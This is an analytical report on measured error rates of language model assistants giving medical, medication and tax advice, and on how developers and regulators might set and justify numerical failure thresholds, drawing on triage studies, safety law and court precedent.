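Whether it is better to wait for safer self-driving cars depends partly on how people react to early mistakes. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, self-driving cars available now would prevent 20% of them, and a version ready in five years would prevent 80%. If everyone could switch at once, waiting would mean 200 more deaths a year, or 1,000 in all. But suppose an early crash might lead the government to ban the cars for two years just as the better version became ready. The ban would lead to 1,600 more deaths, so releasing the first version would save lives on average only if the chance of a ban were below about 63%. The case for releasing it would be stronger if developers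 needed experience on real roads to build the better one.

This calculation also leaves out consent. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier discusses the objection that a drug company can't ignore the rules on clinical trials just because some patients would have died of cancer anyway. Pedestrians near a self-driving car haven't agreed to take part in a test. People who ask an assistant for advice have more choice, though they may not know how often it is wrong. A parent who follows bad advice can also harm a child who had no say.

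Self-driving cars are an imperfect guide to how many errors assistants should be allowed, because a robotaxi usually replaces a human driver, while an assistant may replace a doctor, a web search or nothing. Requiring an assistant to match a careful and competent adviser would protect people who might otherwise have asked one. But an assistant that fell short of that standard could still be better than nothing for someone who would have ignored chest pain.

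## How often language model assistants give wrong advice

Measured error rates for language model assistants range from zero to more than half, and one study found both extremes in a single product. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT that January. The feature recommended hospital care for every patient with a stroke, meningitis or another textbook emergency. For two less obvious emergencies, 52% of its answers were not urgent enough.

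### Sixty cases, 16 times each

Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Three physicians then decided whether the patient in each of the 60 vignettes should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency.

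The researchers gave ChatGPT Health each vignette 16 times, for 960 answers in total. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. For each answer, the assistant had to choose one of the four levels. The table covers the 30 vignettes with a single right answer.

| Right level of care | Vignettes | Answers | Correct |
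|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48% |

The 52% is 33 misses in the 64 answers in the last row. Those answers concern only two illnesses, an asthma attack, which accounts for 28 of the misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone with diabetes. The researchers tested the textbook emergencies separately and found no misses in 128 answers. Including those would lower the miss rate to 17% (33 in 192). How often the assistant misses real users' emergencies depends on which emergencies they have, so neither figure measures it.

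In 65% of its answers about patients who could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than they needed, usually by telling them to book an appointment and never by sending them to the emergency department. Rule-based symptom checkers did about as badly with such cases in the 2015 audit, though that audit used different vignettes.

In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the recommended level shifted in 13% of answers with a relative's comment and 3% of those without. The effect was milder than these figures suggest, because only about half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a comment stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The researchers found that comments had no significant effect on under-triage in the clear cases.

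A fault in ChatGPT Health's suicide safeguards is harder to explain away. The product can display a banner with a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests. Only four of 14 such vignettes triggered the banner, so any user whose message resembles the other ten could go without it.

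The researchers did not give the vignettes to nurses or members of the public, so the study has no human figure to compare with the 52%. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini during the test, and ChatGPT has since moved to newer models.

### The same emergencies in four formats

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far. Ramaswamy and colleagues had expected their design to overstate the assistant's performance, arguing that an assistant that misses emergencies in tidy descriptions is unlikely to do better with the incomplete ones that patients write.

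In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on the 60 vignettes, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They presented the vignettes either in the original wording or rewritten in a patient's words, and asked the models either to pick a lettered option or to write an ordinary answer. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia.

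| Patient's message | Form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Written | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The format hardly changed overall accuracy, but it tripled the measured rate of missed emergencies, partly because the scale has no level for same-day care. When the models answered the rewritten ketoacidosis case in prose, they typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which also judged the written answers, often had to classify this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counts as a miss. A physician who reviewed a sample of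 the answers considered this kind of advice safe.

The format can also shift the error rate in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that natural conversation restored the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger retest.

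Their results are a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which assistants miss emergencies, but they don't show that the assistants handled the asthma case correctly. When the vignette gave only symptoms, the models sent the patient to the emergency department in fewer than half of attempts in every format. The three original physicians thought the patient had to go there, but the reviewing physician doubted that someone who could still speak in full sentences needed to. Until doctors agree on the right answer, more testing can't settle whether the models made an error.

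Small tests can also overstate an assistant's accuracy. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini recognised all five emergencies in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, while the NHS 111 online symptom checker told one patient to expect a nurse's call instead of going straight to hospital. But an assistant that misses one emergency in three would still recognise all five in 13% of such tests.

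### Whether to take another painkiller

Questions about over-the-counter painkillers have firmer answers, because the packet states the dose, the interval and the daily limit. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected 230 questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. The right answer was yes for 74 and no for 114. The other 42 lacked necessary information, such as the time of the last dose, or needed a clinician's judgement.

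The researchers asked eight models each question five times and scored the most common answer. The table shows four of the models, with two extra rows for the newest, GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Model | Correct overall | Prohibited doses approved | Unclear cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
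| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with a checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with the label's facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |

GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.6 Terra had nearly the same overall accuracy, but GPT-4o mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. GPT-5.6 Terra more often erred by treating a question as unclear when the answer was clear from the label. That error is inconvenient for someone with a headache, but much safer than wrongly telling them they can take a dose. A program that always answered no would have scored 49.6% and approved no prohibited doses.

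The checklist told the model to consider the strength, earlier doses, timing and missing information. It cut approvals of prohibited doses from 17 to 6 out of 114, but the model also classified many more answerable questions as unclear. Giving the model the facts on the label raised its accuracy without reducing those approvals, so the remaining errors were not simply due to missing information about the limits.

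Some false approvals were more dangerous than others. The label on Extra Strength Tylenol allows 3,000 mg of acetaminophen a day, while the general maximum is 4,000 mg. Someone who takes 3,500 mg exceeds the label's limit but runs far less risk than someone who takes twice the general maximum.

No pharmacists or members of the public took the test. The two people who labelled the questions agreed on 222 of the 230, so most questions have an answer that a careful reader can find, but this agreement isn't a human score on the test because their labels set the correct answers. An older test, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, did include a human comparison. Physicians and ChatGPT answered 70 real drug queries from health professionals, and all three blinded evaluators found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's answers. That test used GPT-3.5, which is several generations out of date, so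 its result is weak evidence about current assistants.

### Doctors and models on the same cases

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of language models with people, used 100 real cases in which a general physician had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers then checked which actions each model recommended and which it left out.

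Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a necessary test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice. Four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering had the lowest rates of potential severe harm.

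The researchers updated the study in 2026 with a randomised trial of 101 physicians, who each answered six of the cases. Physicians who could use GPT-5.4 did better than those who could use only conventional resources, but many AI systems scored higher on their own than physicians with GPT-5.4 did. The assisted physicians often left out the model's good suggestions. The comparison used a score that weights errors by severity, so it doesn't show how the physicians' rate of severe harm compares with the models' 2.9% to 24.6%.

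These results may not carry over to patients. A physician writing to a specialist supplies a medical record and a sensible question, but members of the public often don't know which of their symptoms matter.

### Tax returns and savings

A complete tax return is a harder test than a single question, because one wrong entry makes the whole return wrong. In 2025, the American tax software company Column Tax released TaxCalcBench, a set of 51 fairly simple federal returns with all the taxpayers' information supplied. The best model at the time got fewer than a third of them entirely right. The models misread tax tables, miscalculated and misjudged who was eligible for credits.

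The share of entries that were wrong could be much lower than two thirds, because a single wrong entry makes the whole return wrong. If a return has 50 entries and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete only 36% of returns without an error. Models have become much better at long calculations since 2025, so the result isn't a measure of today's error rate.

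Human preparers did worse in GAO's undercover visits, but they had to get the facts by questioning their customers, which the models in this test did not have to do.

Users can also supply wrong facts. Later in 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked several assistants how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot didn't point out that the allowance was £20,000, though a competent adviser would have corrected the figure before discussing investments. This was one question, and the assistants have since changed, so it illustrates a type of error but can't show how common it is. Single answers also can't show how often assistants would fail a suitability review.

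### When people use the assistant themselves

An assistant can do well on a test and still fail to help its users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and what to do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

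When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time but recommended the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and significantly worse at naming a condition.

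In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many users left it out of their final answer, perhaps because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct and the users couldn't tell which.

All three models date from 2024 and have been superseded. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer explanations, but the results still depend on what people do with the advice. In another randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people chose the right level of care in 54.8% of cases before using ChatGPT and 54.2% afterwards. A symptom checker called Ada raised the figure from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT may have helped people recognise emergencies, though the trial included too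 few to be sure, and it made people less likely to recognise when they could stay at home.

An assistant's error rate is a poor estimate of how many people end up doing the wrong thing, because people often don't follow its advice. In that trial, when people started with a wrong answer and Ada gave them the right one, they switched only 37% of the time. If half of a group would choose correctly without help and the other half switched at that rate, even a perfect adviser would raise the share of correct decisions only from 50% to 68.5%. Caution also protects people from bad advice. Those who started with the right answer and got wrong advice from Ada kept their own answer 72% of the time.

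### What the user leaves out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of their transcripts and found that 16 users began with an incomplete description, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start after somebody has done the difficult work of turning a complaint into a clear medical question. It cites an old study of 80 new patients at a clinic, in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of them.

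This supports OpenAI's objection that a single message is an unfair test, provided that the assistant asks for missing information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether 11 models do so, using cases that reveal the patient's information in stages. It told the models to be brief, safe and clear about what to do next. When the right next step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of their answers. More often, they recommended care before they knew enough to choose it.

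Some of those answers may have been more useful than the score indicates. In one example, a dizzy user gets advice to sit down, a list of symptoms that call for an ambulance, and several questions at the end. The researchers consider this confusing because the user has to work out which part to follow. Fraile Navarro and colleagues view such answers more favorably. In their retest, 60% of written answers made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question. The safety of such conditional advice depends a good deal on whether a frightened person reads all of it.

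### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Two people can describe the same problem and get different advice. In the Oxford trial, two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Wu and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the recommendation.

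However, a model can give the same wrong answer consistently. In the painkiller test, GPT-5.6 Terra answered each question five times. On average, 93.6% of its answers to a question matched its most common answer, but that answer was right only 54.8% of the time. A user who checks a wrong answer by asking again will usually get the same one.

It would help if assistants sounded less sure when they were wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged. Newer models may do better. In *ELICITED* (2026), a test of interactive triage based on hospital records, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they seriously underestimated a patient's urgency. Lower confidence could be used to pass doubtful cases to a nurse,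 if the drop is large enough to notice.

Referring doubtful cases to someone else lowers the error rate on the rest, but there can be many cases to refer. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each level of urgency instead of writing an answer. With a 5% allowance for error, the best could decide for only about half of users whether there was an emergency. These models are not chat assistants, but an assistant that had to stay below a set error rate could face the same problem.

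### What developers know about current models

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports the most favourable comparison with doctors. Physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. Other physicians then compared those answers with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. They rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026, above the physicians' answers, and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own product and did not publish the rates of these failures. The reviewers also judged only written answers, and the Oxford trial shows that people can still make poor decisions after getting good answers.

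GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the newest OpenAI model covered here with published health scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders award points for meeting items on physicians' checklists, and OpenAI adjusts the total for the length of the answer. A safe answer that omits some useful details therefore loses points, so the score does not mean that 35% of the model's answers are errors.

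OpenAI also tests its models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors in this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it selected conversations with reported errors. The test is useful for comparing two models, but it can't measure how often either one misleads a typical user.

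OpenAI automatically monitors health conversations in ChatGPT, which gives it evidence about ordinary use. In June 2026 it reported that the share of responses flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not publish the share itself. A 71% fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. If each asked one question, a 2.9% share would mean about 6.7 million flagged answers a week, and a 0.29% share would mean about 670,000.

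Even the missing figure would not be a complete error rate, because a monitor that checks for factual problems can wrongly flag a correct answer. It may also pass an answer that contains only true statements, even though the assistant never asked about chest pain. Nor can it detect whether the user went to hospital.

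## Choosing and justifying a failure threshold for an assistant

A failure threshold is a limit, stated in advance, on the errors tolerated from an assistant on a named task. Before choosing the number, a developer, regulator or hospital has to define the task and decide what counts as an error, which errors are serious, what users would otherwise rely on, and how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI in general. Accuracy depends on developers' choices about what to measure, how to balance the measures, which data to test on and what level to accept, even though it looks like a technical property.

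### The task and its errors

A single threshold for everything an assistant does would mean little, because the same product answers questions about heart attacks and holiday plans. Regulators set error limits on people for narrow tasks. The 5% limit in US nursing homes, for example, covers giving drugs but not prescribing them. A similarly narrow task for an assistant would be advising adults with chest pain whether to go to hospital now.

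A nurse on a drug round knows what the task is, but an assistant's user chooses the subject. Someone having a heart attack may ask for a heartburn remedy. If the developer defines the task by the words people type, the count will leave out those users, who may be the ones in most danger. It is safer to define the task by the user's symptoms, such as any pain, pressure or burning in the chest, whatever the user thinks is causing them.

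The nursing home guidance is also a good model for defining errors, because it settles awkward cases in advance, which helps inspectors reach the same count. But for chest pain there is no doctor's order to check against, so a panel of doctors has to agree on the right advice and decide beforehand how to score an answer such as "go to hospital if the pain spreads to your arm". The panel could borrow British financial reviewers' rule of judging advice by what a competent adviser should have known at the time. Under that rule, an assistant that never asked about other symptoms would have made an error even if its answer fitted everything the user typed.

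Nursing homes are also a precedent for counting serious errors separately, since they have to avoid every significant medication error as well as keep their overall medication error rate under 5%. A total ban on serious errors would not work for a popular assistant, because it answers so many questions. An inspector who watches 25 doses may well see no significant error, but an assistant that answers ten million chest pain questions a year and makes a serious error in one of every 100,000 answers will make about two a week. A very low limit on the serious error rate would be more realistic, along with a duty to correct any serious error that testers can reproduce.

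### Comparing expected harm

The next step is to compare the assistant with whatever its users would otherwise have relied on. For each type of error *i*, let *aᵢ* be the assistant's error rate, *cᵢ* the comparator's error rate and *hᵢ* the harm that one such error does. The assistant is tolerable if

Σ *aᵢhᵢ* ≤ Σ *cᵢhᵢ*

The assistant's expected harm, which is the sum of each error rate times the harm of that error, must not exceed the comparator's. All the rates need the same denominator, here the number of users, so sensitivity and specificity have to be converted first.

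Suppose 10,000 people with chest pain consult an assistant, and 500 of them have an emergency. For now, we count only misses and assume that each does the same harm. If all 10,000 would otherwise have phoned a nurse line with the same 84% sensitivity as the nurse in the Swedish survey, the nurses would have missed 80 of the 500 emergencies, so the assistant is allowed up to 80 misses.

Now suppose 60% of users would have asked nobody, and half of the emergencies among them would have gone untreated. That group has 300 emergencies, so 150 go untreated. The nurse line gets the other 200 and misses 32, which brings the baseline to 182 misses. If everyone would instead have seen a doctor with a sensitivity of 99%, the baseline is five.

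| What the users would otherwise have done | Emergencies missed, out of 500 | Lowest tolerable sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All phone a nurse line | 80 | 84% |
| 60% ask nobody, 40% phone the nurse line | 182 | 64% |
| All see a doctor | 5 | 99% |

An assistant with a sensitivity of 90% would pass in the first two situations and fail in the third. Somebody has to find out which situation is closest to the truth, and the developer has an interest in finding that most users had no other source of advice. The threshold also depends on guesses. If only a fifth of the emergencies among people who asked nobody went untreated, instead of half, the minimum tolerable sensitivity in the middle row would rise from 64% to about 82%.

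The FDA's approval of the home HIV test is the clearest precedent for counting people who would otherwise do nothing, though it also depended on a forecast of who would use the test. For assistants, researchers can measure the baseline more directly with a trial in which a control group does whatever it normally would, as in the Oxford trial. Wu and colleagues used a hypothetical "Do Nothing" option as their reference. In their cases, a doctor had already decided to consult a specialist, so doing nothing was probably more dangerous for those patients than for the average person with a question.

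Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the standard should depend on the system's role. In their example, software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients has to outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements ordinary visits to a family doctor, a lower standard may be enough. An assistant can play both roles at once, because its developer doesn't control which users stop phoning a nurse and rely on the assistant instead.

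This makes the 64% threshold less neutral than it looks. An assistant that just met it would miss as many emergencies in total as the baseline, but the number missed would fall from 150 to about 109 among people who would have asked nobody and rise from 32 to about 73 among those who would have phoned the nurse. A threshold of 84% would protect the nurse's callers, but it would also rule out an assistant with a sensitivity of 75%, which would miss 57 fewer emergencies than the baseline. The developer could avoid some of this conflict by having the assistant recommend the nurse line first and advise only people who can't or won't phone.

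The example also assumes that people follow the advice they get. If one in ten ignored advice from a nurse or the assistant to go to hospital, the baseline in the middle row would rise to about 199 untreated emergencies. The assistant would then need a sensitivity of about 67%, because it would be advising more people than the nurse line did, and some of them would ignore it.

### Adding false alarms

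The nurse in the Swedish survey also sent 66 of every 100 other patients to hospital unnecessarily. At that rate, 9,500 users without an emergency would receive 6,270 needless referrals. People who ask nobody make fewer needless trips. If one in five of them went to hospital, the mixed group would make 3,648 needless trips, including 2,508 caused by the nurse line.

The table assigns one unit of harm to a needless referral and shows results for three values of the harm from a miss. It compares the two baselines with two hypothetical assistants, one that sends everyone to hospital and one that is more selective than the nurse, with 4,000 needless referrals and 120 misses.

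| | Misses | Needless referrals | Total harm if a miss counts as 20 | As 50 | As 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse line for everyone | 80 | 6,270 | 7,870 | 10,270 | 14,270 |
| 60% ask nobody, 40% phone the nurse line | 182 | 3,648 | 7,288 | 12,748 | 21,848 |
| Assistant that sends everyone to hospital | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Selective assistant | 120 | 4,000 | 6,400 | 10,000 | 16,000 |

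Compared with the nurse line, the selective assistant is tolerable if a miss counts as much as 20 or 50 false alarms, but not if it counts as much as 100. The assistant that sends everyone to hospital is tolerable at 50 and 100, although its advice contains no information. At 20, an assistant as good as the nurse would do more harm than the mixed baseline, because it would send to hospital so many people who would otherwise have stayed at home and been fine.

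Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold is the precedent for weighing the two errors against each other, but their method was for one patient at a time. When 9,500 people go to hospitals unnecessarily, each of them lengthens the queue for the rest, so the last thousand false alarms may do much more harm than the first thousand. The sum in the rule doesn't account for this because it gives every false alarm the same weight.

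Trauma services avoid the problem by setting separate limits on under-triage and over-triage. An assistant's developer has less reason than a trauma centre to limit over-triage, because it doesn't pay for the unnecessary hospital visits the assistant causes but may face lawsuits and bad publicity over a missed heart attack. Without a limit on false alarms, the developer would be tempted to make the assistant send nearly everyone to hospital.

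Separate ceilings also make the values behind a threshold easier to see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that combining several measures into one score hides how much weight each received, though reporting them separately only postpones the weighting until someone sets the limits.

However, ceilings that exactly match the nurse's performance would be too rigid. An assistant with a sensitivity of 95% would fail if it sent 70% of the other users to hospital, because the nurse sent only 66%. Compared with the nurse, that assistant would avoid 55 misses but make 380 extra referrals, or about seven for each miss avoided, and most people would probably accept that exchange. A better threshold would apply the expected-harm rule and add a looser ceiling for each kind of error, so that no assistant could pass by making far too many errors of one kind to avoid the other.

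All of this assumes that the assistant replaces the comparator. For a model that works alongside a doctor, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a limit on how often both are wrong about the same case. In its example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%. The paper suggests, as one possible limit, not using a model when shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independent errors. In the example they are about 2.1 times that number, so the model would fail even though it makes fewer errors than the clinicians.

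That limit may be too strict unless hospitals allow for the difficulty of the cases. Suppose half the cases are so easy that nobody gets them wrong. The clinicians would then be wrong in 19% of the hard cases and the model in 15%. Even with independent errors, both would be wrong in about 1.4% of all cases, which would account for nearly all of the excess in the example. Under the paper's proposal, hospitals would break down the results by type of case, which could reveal this effect.

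### Limits that don't depend on the comparator

An assistant can pass a relative test by matching poor advice. If it matches the nurse line, it misses 80 emergencies among 10,000 users and 80,000 among ten million. This is acceptable under the expected-harm rule, because nurses advising the same users would have missed as many. But a developer may be able to prevent many of the 80,000 misses with one change to a model, which makes failing to prevent them harder to defend.

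The assistant can also make the comparator worse. If so many people switch to the assistant that the nurse line closes, the next version's users will have nobody else to ask. In the example, the tolerable sensitivity would drop from 84% to 50%, and a worse product would pass. Whoever sets the threshold could prevent this by keeping the comparator at its original level.

Absolute limits avoid both problems. HSE, the British safety regulator, has the best developed system, which classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which extended these bands beyond nuclear power, reports that consultation drew more than 150 responses and that respondents accepted the framework as universally applicable.

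HSE's guideline puts the top of the tolerable band at a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 for a member of the public, and the broadly acceptable band starts at one in a million. These figures don't suit medical advice, because they are meant for dangers that an industry adds to people's lives, while a person with chest pain is in danger before asking anyone. Suppose one missed emergency in 20 leads to a death that prompt treatment would have prevented. The nurse line's 80 misses would then mean four deaths among 10,000 callers, or one in 2,500. If each person called once a year, that would be four times HSE's limit. But closing the line would leave half of the 500 emergencies untreated, and about 12 people would die instead of four.

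The bands are still useful if someone chooses new boundaries. A regulator might refuse any chest pain assistant that misses more than one emergency in three, even if its users have no alternative, and require no further improvement from one that misses fewer than one in 100. Between those levels, the developer would have to keep reducing misses as far as is reasonably practicable.

Under British safety law, a precaution is reasonably practicable unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose two extra questions would prevent 20 of the 80 misses and take each user 30 seconds to answer. Across the 10,000 conversations, that is about 83 hours, or four hours per miss prevented, so the developer should clearly add the questions. Having a doctor review each conversation for ten minutes would take about 1,667 hours. If this prevented 70 misses,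 it would take about 24 hours of a doctor's time per miss. It is much harder to say whether that is grossly disproportionate, especially if the doctors would otherwise be treating other patients.

In industry, someone outside the company can challenge its judgment about which precautions are practicable. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* sets out how inspectors should judge particular cases when they assess operators' safety reports. Most developers of assistants have no such inspector, and a company that makes this judgment alone may well reject expensive precautions as impracticable.

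### What a court expects behind a number

Government agencies that set a tolerance may have to defend it in court. The US Department of Health, Education and Welfare shared the cost of welfare payments to families with children. In 1975 it decided to withhold money from any state in which more than 3% of payments went to ineligible families or more than 5% were overpayments. Thirteen states and Los Angeles County sued, and California joined them, in *State of Maryland v. Mathews* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1976).

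The judge held that the department could lawfully set a tolerance, because eliminating every error was unrealistic. But the tolerance had to be "reasonable and supported by a factual basis", and the department's figures, 3% and 5%, were not. The department had originally chosen them without any study, because the Secretary thought states could reach them and the public would accept them.

The department later relied on a study by the research company Westat, which had found the 5% limit unachievable under existing conditions and recommended a temporary limit of 9%. An internal memorandum showed that officials had met Westat's researchers to make sure they offered no opinion on using the figures for penalties. In the first half of 1975, only nine states met the 3% limit and two met the 5% limit. The judge also criticised the department for not answering the states' main objections, and struck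 down both limits as arbitrary.

ACEP's 2% tolerance for missed cardiac events had a similar basis. The college considered the number realistic and asserted that most patients and providers would accept it. The judge did not say that these were bad reasons for a tolerance. The department erred by assuming that its numbers were achievable and then defending them with a study that suggested they were not.

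Another weakness of the tolerance, though it was not the basis for the decision, was that states lost money for paying families too much but not for paying them too little. A state could therefore protect its budget by deciding doubtful cases against families. Similarly, an assistant with a limit only on missed emergencies could meet it by sending everyone to hospital.

After Maryland won the case, the department revoked the tolerance rule and began to demand repayment for every error identified. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Maryland Department of Human Resources* (1982) upheld a demand for $124,417, reasoning that the law allowed a tolerance but did not require one. This was less harsh than it sounds, because the department charged Maryland only for the errors it found and did not extrapolate them to the whole caseload. Penalties for exceeding a tolerance soon returned. GAO's *Better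 Management Information Can Be Obtained From the Quality Control System* describes these penalties as part of the programme and estimates that more than $900 million of these welfare payments were wrong in 1978.

The decision concerns federal agencies, so it would not stop a company from choosing any threshold it liked. It is still a good guide to what a written justification should contain. The evidence should come before the number, the researchers should be free to call the number unreasonable, and whoever sets it should answer the main objections. For the chest pain assistant, the record might look like this:

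| Decision | Choice | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The nurse line, at its present accuracy | Some users would otherwise phone it | A trial showing what users really do |
| Weight of a miss | 50 needless referrals | A panel of patients and doctors chose it | Evidence of overcrowded hospitals |
| Misses | No more than 16% of emergencies | Matches the nurse line | A better model, or a cheap way to reduce misses |
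| Needless referrals | No more than 75% of other users | Allows some extra caution | A different weight for a miss |
| Serious errors | Correct any that testers can reproduce | The same error could reach many users | Nothing foreseeable |

Publishing such a record invites criticism, because it shows that the assistant may miss 16% of emergencies. HSE considered a similar objection to its nuclear limits, that discussing risks in public only leads people to object to things that don't really bother them. It replied that many people were bothered, and that the public should have an accurate account of the risks and how they are controlled.

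### What AI rules now require

No developer, regulator or standards body appears to have published a maximum rate of wrong advice for language model assistants. The closest is probably the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. The 2024 technical document behind the standard counted among those risks seriously inaccurate content in services such as medical information, so the limit may cover some wrong medical advice. But the limit applies to all 31 risks combined, and a separate clause on accuracy only requires companies to take technical measures to reduce errors.

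The EU's AI Act regulates accuracy more directly but gives no number. *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the developer, must declare in the instructions for use what that level is and how it is measured. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The Act therefore requires something very like a failure threshold, but lets the provider choose it.

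The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. This resembles the British duty to keep reducing risk, because an error rate that is appropriate today may stop being appropriate once better models are available.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Cooley, a law firm, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

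Many assistants may never come under Article 15. The high-risk list includes systems that triage emergency patients, but not those that give general advice on tax or investments. A medical device counts as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment before sale. A general-purpose assistant that doesn't claim a medical purpose could fall outside both groups, even if millions of people ask it about symptoms such as chest pain.

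Technical standards are unlikely to supply a numerical threshold. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the European standards bodies, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page still lists the separate standard on accuracy as a draft. In its non-binding guide to the accuracy rules, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), tells providers to keep their systems above minimum levels that the providers themselves set in advance.

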